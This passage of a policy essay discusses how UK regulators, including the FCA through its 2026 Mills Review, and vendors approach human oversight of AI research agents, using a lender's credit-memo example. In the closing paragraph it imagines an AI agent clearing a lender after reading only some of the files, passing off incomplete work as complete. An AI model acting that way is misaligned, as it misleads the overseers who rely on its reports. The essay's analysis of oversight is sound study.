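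Much of this debate took place in UK finance in 2026, when the FCA published two documents. The Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, appeared in July and looks ahead to 2030. The FCA's review of good and poor practice followed in October and describes how firms use AI now. The Mills Review covers retail finance, so a loan to a corporate group is outside its scope, but most of its arguments about human review would also apply to the lender.

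### Existing duties, whatever the tool

The FCA has long said that it will not write rules specifically for AI, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The Mills Review supports that policy. It concludes that the current framework is sound and recommends "disciplined and progressive" adaptation, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* notes that firms stay responsible for what happens to customers even when an AI system acts autonomously. FINRA and the American Bar Association take much the same approach to their own rules.

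The best argument for this view is that a duty defined by its result still applies when the tool changes. The lender has to know how much the borrower owes, whether a trainee, a spreadsheet or an agent added up the figures. Guidance tied to a particular use of AI goes out of date sooner. The ABA's example of testing a tool on a sample of contracts was reasonable in July 2024, but it fits research agents poorly. Clear responsibility also gives firms a reason to check the work. A lender would have less to lose from a wrong debt figure if it could blame its vendor.

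But a duty can make someone accountable for an error without specifying how to prevent it. Latham & Watkins writes that firms have struggled to see how the existing framework applies to AI in new and untested situations. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI.

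The Mills Review concedes part of this. Freshfields reports its concern that opaque decisions, and models whose performance drifts, could make it harder for the FCA to identify the person responsible and for senior managers to show "meaningful human control". Firms and others who responded to the review wanted to know what would count as "reasonable steps". For the lender, the question is whether an hour per credit memo is enough, and the manager who sets the hours needs the answer before something goes wrong.

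Jessica Rusu, an FCA board member, said in October that "AI is moving faster than any regulatory framework was designed" (Professional Adviser, *FCA*, 2026). That is a fair reason to prefer general duties to detailed rules, but also a reason for firms to ask what those duties now require.

### What the FCA found at firms

The FCA published its practice review on 19 October, drawing on discussions with industry, its oversight of firms, and programmes in which it helps firms try out AI. According to LawFuel, the review covers the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep working when something fails.

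O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on the companies that supply their AI. A lender using a research agent would run that risk if it accepted the vendor's accuracy figures without testing the agent on corporate groups with several subsidiaries.

Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that inspections and enforcement will follow, because the FCA has found failings at more than 200 financial companies. This suggests that problems are widespread, but it is weak evidence about research agents because the failings concern AI in general. A firm could treat vulnerable customers badly even if its analysts carefully checked every credit memo. Lawyers who advise on compliance also have an interest in predicting enforcement.

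Practitioners disagreed about how useful the review was. Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, called it a timely reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass" in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. He also argued that insurers need different controls for different uses of AI, because a back-office tool carries different risks from one that informs decisions about customers. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

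These views are compatible because a firm can learn from the review that it needs better controls without learning which controls would satisfy the FCA. Rundle was also writing six days before the FCA published its page on agentic AI.

A separate FCA review examined how firms use the most advanced AI models in cybersecurity. MLex's *Financial firms struggle to address AI-discovered cyber flaws, UK FCA says* (2026) reports that AI is finding security flaws faster than firms can deal with them, which puts more pressure on engineers. This resembles the problem of the overloaded reviewer. The FCA suggested stronger human oversight and senior accountability, among other measures.

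Credit analysts could face the same bottleneck when agents draft their memos. If people are already the slowest part of the process, a firm that wants more oversight from them has to hire more people or give each one less to review.

### Setting limits and watching results

According to the Mills Review, the person's job will change as firms delegate more to AI, along an "AI autonomy spectrum" with five roles. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* names the first three, and Freshfields describes the last two. The right-hand column below applies the roles to the lender.

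| Role | How people and AI divide the work | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A person uses AI as a tool, on demand | The analyst asks for the debt figure from one set of accounts |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | The analyst and the agent build the debt schedule company by company |
| Consultant | The AI compares options and recommends one | The agent recommends a committee, and the analyst decides |
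| Approver | The person mainly approves what the AI proposes | The agent writes the memo, and the analyst signs it |
| Observer | The AI acts continuously within limits set in advance, and the person monitors the outcomes | The agent sends each loan to a committee, and the analyst watches for unusual results |

The review found that most retail firms had so far kept people in the first two roles, but it forecasts that this will change by 2030. How far a firm moves away from those roles would depend on the risk of the activity, whether it can reverse a decision, and how good its governance is.

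A firm may also misjudge which role its staff occupy, because the role depends on whether the person has the evidence to disagree. The lender's policy might describe the analyst as taking advice from the agent, but an analyst who sees only a finished memo and has no time to open the accounts is an approver at best.

The case for having people set limits and monitor systems is that reviewing every output may achieve little, as in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. According to Freshfields, the Mills Review considers whether reviewers have the right information and can question what the AI produced, and does not treat a "human in the loop" as a safeguard in itself. Firms would decide where a person's approval is required, what that person should see and how to record a challenge. They would also monitor systems continuously instead of relying on pre-launch tests.

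The review argues that better models still need human oversight "as more is delegated to them", and that a useful answer is not enough if nobody can reconstruct its basis. It also recommends stronger human controls for actions that are high in value or hard to reverse. The lender can correct its memo at any time before making the loan but can't easily get the money back afterwards, so by the review's criteria a person should check the debt before the committee decides.

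This kind of error is hard to catch by monitoring results. A debt ratio of 2.5 is unremarkable, so a system that looks for outliers would be unlikely to flag it, and the loan might not default for years.

A rough calculation shows how well the limits would have to work. Suppose a lender produces 1,000 memos a year and 20 contain a material error. If analysts review every memo and recognise 60% of the errors, they catch 12 and miss eight. If they instead check a random 100 memos more thoroughly and recognise 95% of the errors in those, they catch on average about two of the 20 and miss 18. To miss only eight with random checks, the lender would need limits that prevent about 11 of the 20 errors.

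That may be achievable for errors someone has foreseen. Software could reject a group total unless every subsidiary has its own figure and page reference, which would have stopped the €200 million estimate. It would not stop an agent from copying a figure for the wrong year. Each error found in the thorough sample can also become a new limit, an advantage the calculation leaves out.

The Mills Review also gives a reason firms may keep step approval even if it works poorly. When a regulated firm cannot tell who would bear the loss caused by another company's agent, it is likely to require a person to confirm each step of a transaction. The confirmation then serves to allocate blame, whether or not the person notices a problem.

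### Giving the reviewer a task that is possible

Passi and Singh argue that builders and policymakers treat the user as a safety mechanism without providing what users need to oversee the system. Users get pause buttons, warnings and reminders to review the output. When something fails, they risk being blamed for something they had little control over, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

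Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share responsibility for oversight. They make three recommendations to each group. The examples apply these recommendations to the lender.

| Who acts | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Help users connect the final output to the work behind it | Clicking on €200 million opens the calculation and the one set of accounts it used |
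| Builder | Give users practical controls, and guidance on using them, before the agent starts | A setting forbids estimates in debt figures |
| Builder | Show information selectively, to suit the field, the task and the user | The analyst sees "1 of 5 accounts opened" instead of 92 log entries |
| Deployer | Secure access to records, independent review and a procedure for reporting failures | The vendor must hand over the log after an incident |
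| Deployer | Assign oversight only with enough time, training, authority and expertise | The analyst may delay a loan until the accounts add up |
| Deployer | Extend oversight as the agent's work spreads through the organisation | The credit committee checks how the analyst verified the debt |

Passi and Singh argue most persuasively that better agents won't remove the problem, because failures will become rarer and therefore harder to notice. Products designed to feel seamless make this worse. They want designers to deliberately add friction at points where a person can still inspect or stop the work. They accept that there can be too much friction, since an agent saves little time if someone must review its every action.

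Better tools do not guarantee better review. The improved display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* barely changed people's accuracy, but Queen and colleagues' small trial of a searchable record with an audit agent had more encouraging results.

Sharing responsibility could also dilute it. An analyst might blame the vendor's display, the vendor might blame the lender's training, and the lender might blame the analyst. The FCA's approach avoids this by holding the firm and its senior managers responsible, whoever built the system. The FCA's position on deployers' duties is close to Passi and Singh's, since a firm that gave its reviewers no time or records would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps.

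Regulators and practitioners disagree more about the companies that build AI models. Freshfields notes that in the UK, a company that supplies an AI model may influence customers' decisions without the duties that bind regulated firms. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA study this gap, but does not propose extending regulation immediately. In the meantime, a lender that wants a better log or display has to negotiate with the supplier. A large bank may succeed, but a small lender probably has to accept the product as it is.

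### The vendors' case

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh quote the company's explanation that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and that the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. That agent acts on websites, but makers of research products offer a similar combination, such as CoCounsel Legal's plan and log.

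Vendors can fairly say that an agent's records give a professional more to inspect than most human assistants do, because a trainee rarely writes down every search or keeps every draft. Queen and colleagues' test of AI auditors also showed that such records help.

The weakness is in what the vendors mean by control. The analyst could have interrupted the lender's agent at any step but had no reason to, because the agent did nothing that would normally require permission.

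Vendors also disagree about approval. Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, which puts it closer to the observer role in the Mills Review than to the user's role in OpenAI's announcement. Both companies profit when customers can use agents with less effort, so their assurances should carry little weight without measurements of which errors users catch.

### What practitioners say and what they do

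Practitioners' accounts suggest that they focus their oversight mostly on the finished work. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched the agent at work, and most of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed gave little attention to the agent's plans.

Both samples were small, and software developers' habits may differ from those of auditors or lawyers. People may also overstate how carefully they check, although Felder and colleagues' participants admitted to skimming.

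Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists at work. The team wrote repeatable tasks, ran several agents under fixed conditions, and then examined the outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously. Few professionals could check this much. The team also had evaluation criteria prepared in advance, which a credit analyst does not have for a new borrower. Yet the scientists at first accepted the result that the agent had based on a single fly.

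The wording of a survey question about checking therefore matters. Almost any lawyer would answer yes to "Do you verify AI output?" because the professional rules require verification. "How many of the cited cases did you open for the last brief you signed?" is harder to answer vaguely, and a firm could compare the answer with its database records. Neither question would show whether the lawyer noticed that a case did not support the argument. Only a test with known errors, like Huang and colleagues', can measure that.

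### Requests for clearer examples

Regulators and the industry mostly agree that firms should remain responsible and that AI does not need its own rulebook. They disagree about who should work out what adequate review looks like.

Before the Mills Review reported, the industry body TheCityUK asked for "targeted clarity" on how existing duties apply to specific uses of AI, particularly when several suppliers are involved. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* records a split among the body's members. Some wanted the FCA to publish non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others thought any clarification should respond to clearly defined problems backed by evidence.

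Commentators continued to look to the FCA for help after the review. One contributor to Retail Banker International's *Mills Review industry comments* said that outcomes become harder to demonstrate as AI takes more decisions, and that the FCA now needs to help firms meet the standard it has set. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how its rules for senior managers apply to autonomous AI without changing them.

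A useful example for the lender might look like this:

- *Good practice:* the analyst recalculates every figure that decides which committee sees the loan, using the original accounts, and notes which accounts they opened.
- *Poor practice:* the analyst opens the page that the agent cited, sees a genuine figure and records the debt as checked.

With such an example, the senior manager would know roughly how much time to allow, which is unclear from "reasonable steps". The cautious members of TheCityUK still have a point, because firms tend to treat an official example as all they have to do, and an example written for debt schedules would not help a clinician find a missing trial. Examples based on failures the FCA has seen would be less arbitrary than invented ones, and its work with more than 200 firms should have given it plenty of material.

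### What each side would have to show

Each of the four positions includes a testable claim, but none is based on good measurements of how many errors professionals catch in ordinary work.

| Position | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing duties are enough | Firms with the same duty arrive at similar, effective checks without further guidance | Two lenders both believe they comply, but one allows an hour per memo and the other a day |
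| People should set limits and watch results | Limits and samples together let through no more serious errors than full review, and expose them before anyone suffers a loss | Most serious errors look normal and appear only after a loss |
| Builders and employers must make review possible | Reviewers with time, authority and a usable record catch more errors than colleagues without them | Reviewers feel more confident but catch no more errors |
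| Approval and traceable steps keep the professional in control | Ordinary users of the product catch more errors than people who have only the report | Users approve nearly everything, including planted errors |

A firm or regulator could test several of these claims in one trial. It would plant errors in copies of old credit memos and randomly assign analysts to three groups. The first would have only the report and the accounts. The second would also have the approved plan and the audit trail, and the third would have the same materials as the second and twice the time. If reviewers in one group catch 60% of the errors and those in another catch 75%, the trial would need about 150 planted errors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, treating the errors as independent. Most existing experiments used far fewer, but a large bank could run the trial in a few weeks.

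The FCA may be better placed than any single firm to organise this. It could give the same altered memos to analysts at many lenders, which would show whether firms subject to the same duty check memos equally well. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to test how firms use AI and is building six of the Mills Review's recommendations into its existing work.

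The FCA will soon need similar evidence about its own staff. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more of its oversight, analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner. Its staff will have to notice if, for example, an AI agent clears a lender after reading only some of the files.
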